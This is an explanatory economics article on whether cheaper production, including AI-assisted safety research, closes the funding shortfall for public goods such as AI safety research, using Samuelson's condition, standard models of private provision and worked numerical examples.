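# Voluntary private provision of public goods when production costs fall

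## Public goods, free riding and safety research

Under voluntary provision of a public good, people, firms or governments each decide how much to pay for something they can all use. Economists have long expected such arrangements to supply too little. If research becomes ten times cheaper, do voluntary funders come closer to paying for enough of it, or does the same fraction of the research needed remain unfunded?

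Companies and donors fund much of AI safety research, the work of making AI systems reliable, controllable and harmless. AI systems have begun to do some of this work in place of human researchers, which could make it far cheaper. How much more safety research would then be done depends on who benefits from it and who pays for it.

### What makes a good public

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the modern definition of a public good in 1954. One person's use of it "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*). Economists call this property non-rivalry. In 1959 Richard Musgrave added non-excludability, which means that nobody can easily keep others from using the good. The usual definition now requires both. Unlike a grain of rice, which has neither property, a streetlight has both, and the person who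 pays for it cannot stop a neighbour from seeing by it.

Scientific ideas are usually public goods too. The encyclopedia distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which anyone can use once it is known, from any particular steam engine, which has an owner. But a good can stop being public. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters exclude people who had not paid. Patents and secrecy similarly exclude people from using research.

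Non-excludability makes free riding possible. People contribute less because they benefit from others' contributions anyway. Suppose Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. The station is worth building because its total value to them is 200, and if they split the cost, each gains 25. But if Sally pays alone, she loses 50, while Bob listens for free and gains 100. Each does better by refusing to pay, whatever the other does, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

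### How much is enough

A radio station either exists or does not. Research comes in amounts, so it needs a measure of how far short the supply falls.

In this example, four AI firms can all use the same published safety tests. A team-year of testing costs $12 million, which is the unit cost, p. The first team-year is worth $12 million to each firm, the second $6 million, the third $4 million and the fourth $3 million, and later ones are worth less and less. A user's marginal benefit is the value to that user of one more unit.

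Each firm compares its own marginal benefit with the cost. The first team-year is just worth buying, but the second would cost $12 million and bring the firm only $6 million of benefit. Because all four firms read the same published results, no other firm has a reason to buy a second team-year either. Voluntary provision therefore stops at one team-year, with an outlay (unit cost times quantity) of $12 million.

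For the four firms together, the second team-year is worth four times $6 million, or twice what it costs. The third is worth $16 million to them and the fourth $12 million, exactly its cost. The best quantity is thus four team-years. Economists call it the Samuelson optimum, and it satisfies the Samuelson condition, that the marginal benefits of all n users add up to the marginal cost:

MB₁(Q) + MB₂(Q) + … + MBₙ(Q) = p

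A single contributor *i* stops much earlier, where

MBᵢ(Q) = p

The provision ratio is the voluntary quantity divided by the Samuelson optimum. Here it is one quarter, so the proportional shortfall is 75%. The four firms gain $36 million after costs with one team-year of testing and would gain $52 million with four.

Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, a history of Samuelson's papers on public goods, traces the idea of adding up users' valuations partly to earlier writers on public finance such as Knut Wicksell and Erik Lindahl. Samuelson was more pessimistic than some of them about reaching the optimum. People can hide what a public good is worth to them in the hope that others will pay, so neither a market nor a voluntary scheme of public finance reveals their true valuations. This makes the provision ratio hard to measure outside a laboratory. Even though an accountant can find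 out what contributors spent, the optimum depends on valuations that nobody has to report honestly.

Critics objected that few real goods fit such a pure definition. Samuelson largely agreed, replying in 1955 that his model described an extreme case and that many government activities were blends of public and private goods. Safety research is also a blend, and the proportions vary considerably between kinds of work.

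### Which safety research is public

In safety research, the closest thing to a pure public good is published work that any developer can use, such as a method for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a test for dangerous abilities, or a report on how a system failed. One developer's use of this work doesn't leave less for others.

In March 2025 Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, worked through the classification in detail. Their group drew on two Oxford research centres and on institutes in China, France and elsewhere. They start from the two tests above, which give four types of good, and ask where the parts of AI safety belong. They find public goods at three levels:

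- technical: safe and reliable systems, and the open testing tools that help to produce them
- knowledge: scientific understanding of what AI systems can do and what risks they carry
- institutional: rules and routines for governing AI, such as procedures for responding to incidents

Research inputs such as computing power, funding and specialised staff are rivalrous and excludable, so they behave like private goods even when the resulting knowledge is open to all. A fall in the cost of research is a fall in the cost of these inputs, which does not by itself make the results more or less public.

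Blomquist and colleagues expect safety results to spread even when their owners try to hold them back, because open preprints and open-source code have been normal in the field. They concede that governments may keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead. The field's habit of openness could also change. A result that a company keeps secret is still non-rivalrous, since others could use it at no loss to the company, but it adds nothing to public provision because they have no access to it.

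Some safety work also makes AI systems more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think that content monitoring, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms can be separated from capability research. They consider other work entangled with it, including improvements in reliability and methods for supervising systems on a large scale. Entangled work is often an impure public good, which gives its producer a private benefit as well as benefiting everyone. Private benefits can help fund public goods, as when British ports in the eighteenth century charged ships dues that financed lighthouses. A developer may likewise pay for safety research because it improves the product. But because entangled research also makes systems more capable, developers and governments have a reason to withhold it from their rivals.

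Safety work is closest to a private good when it mainly helps a firm to sell its product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They annoy customers and slow adoption, so every developer has a reason to try to eliminate them, and one that succeeded would gain a large advantage over its competitors. Trout sees no such reward for reducing the risk of a rare catastrophe, since customers cannot observe the risk and the catastrophe may never happen.

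Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models shared and private safety investment together. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms. Safety training by the supplier improves the model for all of them, whereas training by a client firm improves only that firm's version. The clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The supplier may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates are less than the full value of its work. Any shortfall is therefore in the shared investment, as public goods theory predicts. The analysis covers errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

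Many beneficiaries of safety research are outside the AI industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people whose likeness appears in fake intimate images. Because these people bear the harm and the developer does not, developers may have too little incentive to fund research that would reduce it. The Samuelson condition includes the benefit to these people, so leaving them out understates the optimum and overstates the provision ratio.

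However, developers may sometimes want to give results away. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, points to research products and information that developers would benefit from sharing widely. Sharing a finding costs little once it exists, but getting someone to pay for the research is harder.

The effect of lower costs also depends on how contributions combine. In the example of the four firms, every team-year adds to a common total. Blomquist and colleagues describe two other patterns. Some protection is only as good as its weakest link, as when unsafe development in one country endangers all the others. Some depends on a single best shot, such as a breakthrough in formally verifying software, which one well-funded team could make for everyone. Lower costs could help a lot in the best-shot case, since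 one willing payer is enough, but they help less in the weakest-link case if the developer who neglects safety has little interest in it at any price.

Blomquist and colleagues offer a classification and a research agenda but don't estimate the size of the shortfall. They also warn that calling safety a global public good may blur the responsibility of the few companies and states that build the most advanced systems, and that companies may invest less if everyone expects them to share what they find.

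### Spillovers and fixed costs

In an article on whether insurers could push AI developers towards safer conduct, Trout gives a more specific reason to expect a shortfall. He works for a company that sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the answer, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

The argument is that two problems together make exploratory research a poor investment for any one firm, even where it would be a good one for the industry. First, research has spillovers, meaning benefits that reach firms other than the one that paid for it. Economists find spillovers more often with intangible assets, such as algorithms, than with other assets, and safety research produces mostly intangible ones. Second, research has a fixed cost, which a firm must pay before it sells anything and which stays the same however much it sells. Competition divides the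 market, so each firm has fewer sales over which to recover that cost.

Trout does not extend this to all safety research. His counterexample is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Firms have refined this method extensively, and it remains central to their products. He is concerned about work that needs new science, such as controlling AI systems that their operators cannot trust or studying the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

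Trout infers the shortfall in safety research mainly from the features of the research and does not measure its size. His most direct evidence is a survey of machine learning experts, 70% of whom said that safety research should get "more" or "much more" priority. He takes this as a sign of systemic underinvestment, though the survey recorded only opinions. To consider whether competition lowers this kind of spending, he looks at pollution control, where one study found more investment in concentrated industries but later work contradicted it. He considers that literature too thin for confident conclusions. Some industries have solved the problem. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that studies vehicle safety, since they can coordinate far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. Trout calls such cooperation between insurers the exception.

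Cheaper research lowers a project's fixed cost but doesn't change its spillovers. This can get some projects funded while making others worth doing that no firm will fund. Suppose a project is worth $50 million in total, of which $5 million goes to the firm that runs it. At a cost of $30 million, no firm undertakes it, although it would be worth doing. At $3 million, the firm goes ahead and the public gets the rest of the benefit for free. A smaller project, worth $20 million in total and $2 million to the firm, is not worth doing at $30 million. At $3 million it is worth doing, but still no firm will pay for it.

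### Two answers

This is why the effect of cheap production is open to dispute. On one view, it ends the shortfall in provision, because when a public good costs little enough, somebody will want it enough to pay for it alone. If the cost of Bob and Sally's radio station fell from 150 to 15, either of them would gain by building it alone, though each would still prefer the other to pay.

On the other view, the proportional shortfall persists. A lower price raises both the amount that contributors buy and the amount that would be best for everyone, possibly by the same proportion.

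The four firms can illustrate both. Suppose the price of a team-year of testing falls from $12 million to $1.2 million. If its value to each firm keeps tapering off slowly as before, with the tenth team-year still worth $1.2 million, the firms together buy ten when forty would be best. Suppose instead that the first four team-years are worth $12 million, $9 million, $6 million and $3 million to each firm, and a fifth is worth nothing. At the original price, the firms still buy one when four would be best, but at the lower price they buy all four.

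| Case | Unit cost | Voluntary quantity | Samuelson optimum | Provision ratio | Outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price falls | $12 million | 1 | 4 | 25% | $12 million |
| After, if benefits taper slowly | $1.2 million | 10 | 40 | 25% | $12 million |
| After, if benefits run out | $1.2 million | 4 | 4 | 100% | $4.8 million |

In the slow case the firms get ten times as much testing for the same money, yet the shortfall grows from three team-years to thirty. In the other case they reach the optimum while spending less than half as much as before. If they could buy fractions of a team-year, they would buy 4.6, or 94% of the optimal 4.9. A drop in spending on safety research therefore doesn't prove neglect, and the gap may not have closed even if spending holds steady.

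Arithmetic cannot settle which case is closer to reality. Economic models show which assumptions lead to which answer, including what happens when only some contributors' costs fall. Laboratory experiments can measure the provision ratio, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows the optimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts typical contributions in these experiments at 40% to 60% of the optimum. Strictly self-interested players would contribute nothing, so this is a reason not to rely on the simple models alone. However, the experiments use small stakes, and the players are often students.

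Data on real donations, from field experiments and tax records, show how much more people give when giving gets cheaper, but rarely what the optimal amount would be. Goods that have already become much cheaper to produce, such as software and solar power, provide industry-wide evidence, but many other things in those industries changed along with the price.

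## The standard theory: who contributes and how others respond

Any of the four firms in the example might have bought the one team-year of testing. The example doesn't determine which firm pays, or what the others do if one of them buys more. Economists usually study such questions with the model that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) built in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, where each contributor divides a budget between the public good and private spending. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the work that followed, lists applications to households, military alliances and open-source software.

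### Each contributor's choice

There are *n* actors. Actor *i* has an income wᵢ and divides it between private consumption, xᵢ, and a gift of gᵢ units of the public good at unit cost p:

xᵢ + p·gᵢ = wᵢ, with gᵢ ≥ 0

Total supply, Q, is the sum of the gifts. Each actor cares about their own private consumption and about Q, but not about who provides Q. Each chooses the gift that maximizes their utility, taking the others' gifts as fixed. A gift cannot be negative, because nobody can take back what others have given. If no actor could do better by changing only their own gift, the gifts form a Nash equilibrium.

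In *Aggregative Public Good Games*, Cornes and Hartley (2003) add others' gifts to an actor's own income to get the actor's full income. They assume, as Bergstrom and colleagues do, that someone with a higher full income wants more of both private consumption and the public good. When others give more, an actor therefore consumes more and gives less, but reduces the gift by less than the others' increase.

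Suppose three actors each have an income of 100, the public good costs 1 per unit, and each actor's utility is private consumption multiplied by the total supply of the good. Each actor then wants to split full income, which is their own income plus the value of the others' contributions, equally between private consumption and the public good. An actor who expects nothing from the others gives 50. If the others give 50 in total, full income is 150, so the actor wants a supply of 75 and gives 25. Each extra unit from the others reduces the actor's contribution by half a unit.

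When all three actors give 25, each is making the best reply to the other two, and supply is 75. An actor's marginal benefit, measured in private consumption, is xᵢ/Q. In this equilibrium, it is 75/75 = 1, which equals the unit cost, so nobody wants to give more. But the three marginal benefits add up to three times the unit cost, so supply is below the Samuelson optimum. At the optimum, supply is 150, and each actor gives 50 and has a marginal benefit of one third. The provision ratio is thus 50%. Each actor's utility is 5,625 in equilibrium and would be 7,500 at the optimum.

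### Why there is only one equilibrium

Bergstrom and colleagues proved that their model always has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley found a short way to show this. For any total supply Q, they work out how much of it each actor would want to have given. In the example this is 100 − Q, or nothing once supply reaches 100. If supply were 60, each actor would want to have given 40, and these gifts would add up to 120, which is more than the supply. If supply were 90, each would want to have given 10, and the gifts would add up to only 30. At 75, each would want to have given 25, and the gifts add up to exactly 75. As supply rises, the sum of the gifts that actors want to make falls smoothly, so it can equal supply only once.

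This argument still holds if people differ in income and taste, but it depends on the assumption that they want more of the public good as they get richer. If they want less of it, there can be several equilibria. Ley (1996) draws such a case in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*.

By the same reasoning, every actor has a level of supply at which they stop giving, which Cornes and Hartley call the dropout value. It is 100 for each actor in the example. A higher income or a stronger taste for the public good raises it. Anyone whose dropout value is below the equilibrium supply is a full free rider and contributes nothing.

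In the model, everyone decides at once. Ley also describes a version in which one actor decides first and foresees how the others will respond. In the three-actor example, the first mover would do best to give nothing. The other two would then give 33.3 each, and supply would be 66.7 instead of 75. The first mover's utility would rise from 5,625 to about 6,667, while the others' utility would fall. But once the others had given, the first mover would want to give something too, so this works only for an actor who can make a binding commitment not to give.

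### Moving money among contributors

It seems obvious that a transfer from a reluctant contributor to a keen one should raise supply. Economists had assumed so until Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved otherwise. In equilibrium, every contributor's marginal benefit equals the unit cost. Once the unit cost and total supply are known, this condition determines how much the contributor consumes privately, whatever the contributor's income. Adding up all the contributors' budgets gives

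W − pQ = x₁(p, Q) + x₂(p, Q) + … + xₙ(p, Q)

where W is their total income. Individual incomes have dropped out of the equation, so supply depends on the total and not on who holds it. Economists call this result neutrality. It holds even if contributors have quite different tastes, as long as nobody loses more than they were giving.

The three-actor example shows how the gifts adjust:

| Change | Incomes after any tax or transfer | Private gifts | Supply from government or outside donor | Total supply |
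|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 25, 25, 25 | 0 | 75 |
| One actor pays another 10 | 90, 110, 100 | 15, 35, 25 | 0 | 75 |
| A tax of 10 each pays for 30 units | 90, 90, 90 | 15, 15, 15 | 30 | 75 |
| An outside donor supplies 30 units | 100, 100, 100 | 17.5, 17.5, 17.5 | 30 | 82.5 |
| One actor pays the others 20 each | 60, 120, 120 | 0, 40, 40 | 0 | 80 |

After the payment of 10, the actor who lost the money gives 10 less and the one who received it gives 10 more, so everybody still consumes 75. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* reports a laboratory experiment in which redistribution also left total provision unchanged, though individual players adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicts.

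The tax works the same way. Each actor pays 10 to the government and gives 10 less, since a unit from the government is just as good as a unit from a private donor. Crowding out is complete, so 30 units of public supply replace 30 units of private gifts. At a tax of 25 each, private gifts fall to zero and supply is still 75. Any further tax adds to supply in full, and a tax of 50 each would pay for the optimum of 150. In this model, a government can solve the problem, but a programme no larger than the original private gifts leaves supply unchanged.

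An outside donor has more effect because the money is new to the group. Even so, the three actors cut their gifts by 22.5 in total, so only a quarter of the donation adds to supply. Likewise, if any one contributor receives an extra unit of income, supply rises by a quarter of a unit, and so does each contributor's private consumption. A contributor therefore gains just as much when another contributor receives the money as when they receive it themselves. Cornes and Hartley show that this effect shrinks quickly as the number of contributors grows. With ten contributors like these, an extra unit of income adds 1/11 of a unit to supply, and with a hundred it adds 1/101.

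### When someone stops giving

With incomes of 60, 120 and 120, the poorest actor stops giving and consumes the whole 60, because at a supply of 80 their marginal benefit is 60/80, less than the unit cost. This actor has lost 40 in income. The first 25 came out of their gift, and the other two actors replaced it. The remaining 15 came out of their private consumption, and the other two put a third of it, 5 units, into extra supply. The provision ratio rises slightly, from 50% to 53%.

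The poorest actor's utility falls from 5,625 to 4,800, while each richer actor's rises to 6,400. Average utility rises. *In praise of inequality* (De Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) proved more generally that social welfare can rise when inequality is great enough that only the rich provide the public good. Whether it rises depends on how one judges welfare. Ley points out that anyone who looks only at the worst-off person would reject such a transfer.

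A transfer to a contributor from people who give nothing to the public good can benefit everybody. Faias and colleagues explain this result, which comes from work by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler. Suppose one actor has 120 and three others have 50 each. Only the rich actor gives, and supply is 60. If each of the others pays the rich actor 2, supply rises to 63 and each payer's utility rises from 3,000 to 3,024. But a single payment of 2 raises supply by only 1 and leaves the payer worse off, so none of them would pay without an agreement, which voluntary provision lacks.

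### Why a fall in unit cost is different

The neutrality result does not cover changes in the unit cost. A transfer between contributors leaves W and p in Warr's equation unchanged, so the old supply still solves it. A fall in the unit cost changes p, which appears on both sides of the equation.

After a transfer, the three actors can restore exactly what they had before by adjusting their gifts, and they want to do so because a unit of the public good still costs them one unit of consumption. But if the unit cost falls to 0.5, all three want to buy more, because each actor's marginal benefit at a supply of 75 is still 1, twice the cost of another unit. Cornes and Hartley prove that an equal percentage cut in all contributors' unit costs always raises supply in this model. Their proof does not establish whether supply gets closer to the optimum.

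Neutrality also requires all contributors to face the same unit cost, since moving money to someone who can produce more cheaply would raise supply.

Neutrality can also fail because prices change. The model of Bergstrom and colleagues has a single private good and a constant cost of producing the public good, so nothing people do can alter relative prices. Faias and colleagues review work by Antonio Villanacci and Unal Zenginobuz that drops these assumptions. With several private goods, a transfer between people who give nothing can change what they buy, and therefore prices. Contributors' incomes may then buy more or less, leading them to adjust their gifts. Government purchases can also affect prices. For instance, a government that hires researchers to produce the public good may raise their wages and so change what a private donor's money can buy. A suitable programme of this kind can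 make people better off where the simpler model predicts no effect.

Even with several private goods, transfers only among contributors remain neutral if they are made in the good that serves as money. When transfers also involve people who give nothing, supply may rise or fall, so directing money to particular people does not necessarily raise it.

Warr warned that his proof of neutrality did not extend directly to several public goods, but later work found neutrality in that case too, provided that the contributors are linked. In an example from Faias and colleagues, Actors 1 and 2 support one public good, while Actors 2 and 3 support another. If money moves from Actor 1 to Actor 3, Actor 1 gives less to the first good and Actor 3 gives more to the second. Actor 2 then shifts money from the second good to the first, and the supply of both stays the same.

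### Large groups

The model's predictions become harder to believe as the group grows. With *n* actors like the three above, supply is 100n/(n + 1) and the optimum is 50n, so the provision ratio is 2/(n + 1), or 50% for three actors, 18% for ten and 2% for a hundred. Supply never reaches 100, the income of one actor, so even a hundred million such people would together give less than one person's income to a public good. Yet in the 1990s Ley put reported donations to charity in the United States at about 2% of GDP.

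Differences in income make the prediction more extreme. Suppose some actors have an income of 120 and the rest have 100. Once there are five richer actors, they supply 100 units in total, which is the dropout value for everyone else. Nobody with an income of 100 then contributes, however many of them there are.

In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) showed that the fraction of people who contribute falls towards zero as the economy grows. If people have the same tastes, only the richest go on giving. If their tastes differ as well, those with the highest dropout values go on giving, and these may be people of ordinary income who care unusually strongly about the good. A tiny fraction can still be a large number of people, as Cornes and Hartley note. But real charities have donors at all levels of income, and Andreoni concluded that the model had little,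 if any, predictive power for charity. He argued that it needed to include motives for giving other than wanting more of the public good.

That objection is strongest for mass charity and weaker where a public good has only a few potential funders, each large enough to affect total supply. The prediction that some of these funders will pay and the rest will hold back is not absurd.

### Warm glow

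Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, supplied such a motive. People may give out of guilt, sympathy or social pressure, or because they enjoy it. He called the satisfaction people get from the act of giving "warm glow". In his model, an actor's utility depends on private consumption, total supply and the actor's own gift, so a gift from someone else, or a unit supplied by the government, is not a perfect substitute for the actor's own.

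In the three-actor example, if each unit an actor gives counts twice for that actor, once as part of total supply and once as a gift, utility becomes xᵢ(Q + gᵢ). Each actor then gives 33.3, and supply is 100 instead of 75. If the government again taxes each actor 10 to supply 30 units, private gifts fall by 25 in total, not by 30, and supply rises to 105. Actors get no warm glow from paying a tax, so they reduce their gifts by less than the tax.

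Andreoni derives the same conclusion in general, that crowding out is incomplete. Total provision also increases when money moves from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones, as economists had expected before Warr. Incomplete crowding out is consistent with most measurements, though these vary widely.

The warm-glow theory can fit many different results, depending on the utility function. If utility is xᵢ(Q + gᵢ), the extra satisfaction from a gift fades as total supply grows, and supply stays below 200 however many actors there are, so this version doesn't explain mass charity. If utility is xᵢ·Q·gᵢ, each actor gives more than half their income even in an enormous group. Choosing between the two versions requires evidence about how people give.

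Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2014), in *Why Do People Give?*, criticise experiments that try to identify donors' motives from a single measure of crowding out. If donors have mixed motives, crowding out depends on how much of the good already exists. A donor may care mostly about the extra output when a charity supplies little, but as supply grows, one more unit matters less and the donor gives increasingly for the warm glow.

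Other motives can also keep people giving. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen 2007) models people who pay to make up for harm they cause, for example by buying carbon offsets. In this model, average donations do not fall to zero as the economy grows, because each extra person adds harm as well as being a potential donor. Faias and colleagues describe a model by Robert Sugden in which people feel obliged to give if others do their part. The outcome is efficient if everyone agrees on what each person should contribute. Otherwise, too little of the good is supplied.

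All the calculations above assume that the actors know each other's incomes. Barbieri and Malueg observe that economists understand this case well but know less about voluntary provision without full information. Actors who do not know each other's incomes have to guess what the others will give, and neutrality then holds only under further conditions.

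## Theory: what happens when production gets cheaper for everyone

If the unit cost in the three-actor example falls from 1 to 0.5, each actor still spends 25, so voluntary supply doubles from 75 to 150. The Samuelson optimum also doubles, from 150 to 300, so the provision ratio stays at 50%. Everyone is better off, but the shortfall grows from 75 units to 150.

The result depends on what we assume about how strongly demand for the good responds to its price, both at the current price and at much lower ones.

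### Two points on one demand curve

The model has *n* identical actors and, for now, no income effects, so the amount of the public good an actor wants depends on the good's price but not on the actor's income. Leaving out income effects is a fair approximation when the good takes up a small part of everyone's budget. Each actor's utility is xᵢ + B(Q), where xᵢ is the actor's private consumption and B(Q) is the benefit of the total supply Q, measured in units of private consumption. The marginal benefit, MB(Q), falls as Q grows.

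Let D(p) be one actor's demand, the quantity at which the marginal benefit has fallen to p. Each actor buys more if total supply is below D(p), and nobody buys more once it reaches D(p). Voluntary supply in equilibrium is therefore D(p), however many actors there are. The model doesn't determine how much each actor contributes, because any set of contributions that adds up to D(p) is an equilibrium. *Group size and free riding when private and public goods are gross substitutes* (Gaube, 2000) points out that identical actors without income effects have this continuum of equilibria.

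At the optimum, the marginal benefits of all *n* actors add up to the unit cost, so each actor's marginal benefit is p/n. One actor alone would buy that quantity at a price of p/n. Hence

provision ratio = D(p) / D(p/n)

With ten actors and a unit cost of $10 million, the optimal quantity is what one actor would buy at $1 million. If the unit cost falls to $1 million, voluntary supply rises to that quantity. With *n* actors, an *n*-fold fall in cost always brings voluntary supply to the old optimum. But the lower cost also raises the optimum, in this example to what one actor would buy at $100,000.

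When p falls by 1%, p/n also falls by 1%. Voluntary supply then rises by a percentage equal to the price elasticity of demand at p, and the optimum rises by a percentage equal to the elasticity at p/n. The provision ratio therefore rises if demand is more elastic at p than at p/n, is unchanged if the two elasticities are equal, and falls if demand is more elastic at p/n.

This makes the question hard to settle with data. The elasticity at p might be estimated from purchases people already make, but the elasticity at p/n describes how they would respond at quantities that voluntary provision has never reached.

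### Demand that continues and demand that runs out

Suppose the price elasticity is the same number, e, at every price, so that D(p) = A/pᵉ for some constant A. The provision ratio is then

(A/pᵉ) / (A/(p/n)ᵉ) = 1/nᵉ

and the unit cost has cancelled out. Ten actors supply 10% of the optimum if e is 1, 32% if e is 0.5, and 1% if e is 2, whatever the price. A strong response to price may sound like good news, but here it goes with a larger proportional shortfall. The optimum lies at a price ten times lower than the one each contributor considers, and elastic demand puts it a long way off.

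Now suppose each actor's marginal benefit is 10 − Q. Units beyond the tenth benefit no one, which limits how much of a good such as research is worth producing. At price p, each actor demands 10 − p units, or none if p is above 10. The optimum for ten actors is 10 − p/10.

| Unit cost | Voluntary supply | Samuelson optimum | Provision ratio | Outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 8 | 0% | 0 |
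| 9 | 1 | 9.1 | 11% | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 9.5 | 53% | 25 |
| 1 | 9 | 9.9 | 91% | 9 |

The ratio rises because the optimum can barely grow any further. The elasticity of demand is 1 at a price of 5 but only about 0.05 at a price of 0.5. At first, though, as the price falls from 20 to 10, nobody buys anything while the optimum grows from 8 to 9, so the shortfall widens slightly before it begins to close.

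Cobb–Douglas utility, the usual textbook form, brings income effects back in. Each actor's utility is xᵢ to the power 1 − a, multiplied by Q to the power a, where a is the weight on the public good. The marginal benefit is a·xᵢ/((1 − a)·Q). If each actor has an income of w, setting the marginal benefit equal to p gives a voluntary outlay of

pQ = nwa / (n(1 − a) + a)

and setting it equal to p/n gives an optimal outlay of nwa. Neither outlay depends on the price, so the provision ratio is

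1 / (n(1 − a) + a)

at any unit cost. For ten actors and a weight of 0.1, that is 11%. If each has an income of 100, they supply 11 units at a unit cost of 1, when 100 would be best. At a unit cost of 0.1 they supply 110, when 1,000 would be best. The absolute gap has grown tenfold, from 89 units to 890.

Vassilakis (2017), in the lecture notes *Public goods*, derives the same result with a logarithmic version of this utility function. The unit cost appears in his formulas for both the equilibrium and efficient quantities, but it cancels out of their ratio.

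The provision ratio can also fall. Suppose ten actors each value the first 10 units at 12 per unit and the next 990 at 0.5 per unit. At a unit cost of 10, they buy the first 10 units and there is no shortfall, because another unit would be worth only 5 to the group. At a unit cost of 4, all 1,000 units are worth having, but the actors still buy 10, so the ratio drops to 1%. They buy the rest only when the cost falls below 0.5. Cheaper production can thus create a shortfall by making more units worthwhile for the group before they are worthwhile for any one member.

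When unit costs rise with the quantity produced, the shortfall is smaller, but it does not necessarily depend on the price. Suppose demand has an elasticity of 1 and the cost of each further unit is proportional to the quantity already bought, as might happen if a public good needs scarce specialists. Ten actors who take the going price as given then supply 32% of the optimum, instead of the 10% they would supply at a constant unit cost, because the extra units needed to reach the optimum are more expensive. If every unit becomes ten times cheaper, the ratio is still 32%. *Increasing marginal costs and satiation in the private provision of public goods* (Hayashi and Ohta, 2007) revisits group size and optimality with both rising costs and limited wants.

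### When cheaper production changes how people spend

Cobb–Douglas utility is a special case in which people spend a fixed share of their income on the public good. More generally, they may spend more or less on it when its price falls, depending on the elasticity of substitution, s, between the public good and private consumption. If the unit cost falls by 1%, someone with a constant s wants the quantity of the public good to rise by s% relative to private consumption.

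In equilibrium, then, Q/x is proportional to 1/pˢ. At the optimum it is proportional to 1/(p/n)ˢ, which is nˢ times as much. If m is the share of income that each actor gives, combining these two facts with the budget constraint yields

provision ratio = m + (1 − m)/nˢ

The formula covers the Cobb–Douglas case, where s is 1. It also shows why income effects matter little for a good that takes up a small part of people's budgets. If m is close to zero, the ratio is close to 1/nˢ, as it was with a constant price elasticity and no income effects.

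The next table covers ten actors who each contribute 1.1% of their income when the unit cost is 1. Each cell shows the provision ratio, with the share of income contributed in brackets.

| Unit cost | s = 0.5 | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4% (1.1%) | 11.0% (1.1%) | 2.1% (1.1%) |
| 0.1 | 31.9% (0.4%) | 11.0% (1.1%) | 10.9% (10%) |
| 0.01 | 31.7% (0.1%) | 11.0% (1.1%) | 53% (53%) |
| 0.001 | 31.6% (0.04%) | 11.0% (1.1%) | 92% (92%) |

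As production gets cheaper, the ratio rises towards 100% if s exceeds 1 and falls towards 1/nˢ if s is below 1. For ten actors with an s of 0.5, that lower limit is about 32%. The fall can be large when the actors start out giving a lot. If these ten actors give half their income at a unit cost of 1, the ratio drops from 66% to 38% when the cost falls to 0.01.

Where the gap does close, it closes because the actors have hardly any income left to contribute. With an s of 2, they reach 92% of the optimum only after costs fall a thousandfold, and by then they give 92% of their income. It is hard to imagine companies or donors doing this for any one public good. If they give a realistic share of their budgets, the proportional shortfall in these models stays roughly the same as costs fall.

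A good has a high s when private spending is a good substitute for it. *Localized Prosocial Preferences, Public Goods and Common-Pool Resources* (Tilman, Dixit and Levin, 2018), which uses the same family of functions, gives examples from climate policy. Private spending is a good substitute in coastal protection, where a town can restore natural landscapes that weaken storm surges for everybody, or each household can raise its own house. There are few private alternatives to cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In the formula, when substitutes are close, the provision ratio starts very low and rises somewhat as production gets cheaper. When substitutes are poor, the ratio starts higher, but lower costs don't raise it.

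### Spending and welfare

In this family the ratio depends on the price only through m, so the gap narrows only if contributors spend more on the good. One could then test whether the gap had narrowed by checking whether spending rose after the good became cheaper, without needing to know the unobservable optimum.

The test fails for other kinds of demand. If price elasticity is constant at 2 and there are no income effects, a tenfold fall in cost raises outlay tenfold, yet ten actors still supply only 1% of the optimum. When marginal benefit is 10 − Q, cutting the unit cost from 5 to 1 lowers outlay from 25 to 9 but raises the provision ratio from 53% to 91%. Outlay is also 9 at a unit cost of 9, where the ratio is 11%, so an observer who knew only the outlay couldn't tell these two situations apart.

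The provision ratio also doesn't measure the welfare loss from the shortfall, which is the total benefit, net of cost, of the units between voluntary supply and the optimum. With a constant price elasticity e, a tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number of these missing units by 10ᵉ and divides the net benefit of each by ten. So although the ratio is constant, the loss grows if e is greater than 1, stays the same if e equals 1, and shrinks if e is less than 1.

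Suppose that D(p) is 100/p², which has an elasticity of 2:

| Unit cost | Voluntary supply | Samuelson optimum | Net gain from voluntary supply | Net gain at the optimum | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 190 | 1,000 | 810 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,900 | 10,000 | 8,100 |

The ten actors gain ten times as much from the good as before, but they also forgo ten times as much because many more worthwhile opportunities now exist. This increase in forgone gains doesn't mean that cheaper production has harmed anyone.

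In the Cobb–Douglas case, the loss from voluntary supply, measured as a percentage of income, is the same at every unit cost. For the ten actors with a weight of 0.1 on the public good, moving to the optimum would be worth as much as a 15% rise in everybody's income. Vassilakis's formula for the difference in utility also omits the unit cost. If actors want no more of the good beyond some quantity, the loss shrinks quickly as the unit cost falls. When each actor's marginal benefit is 10 − Q, the loss is about 101 at a unit cost of 5 and 4 at a unit cost of 1.

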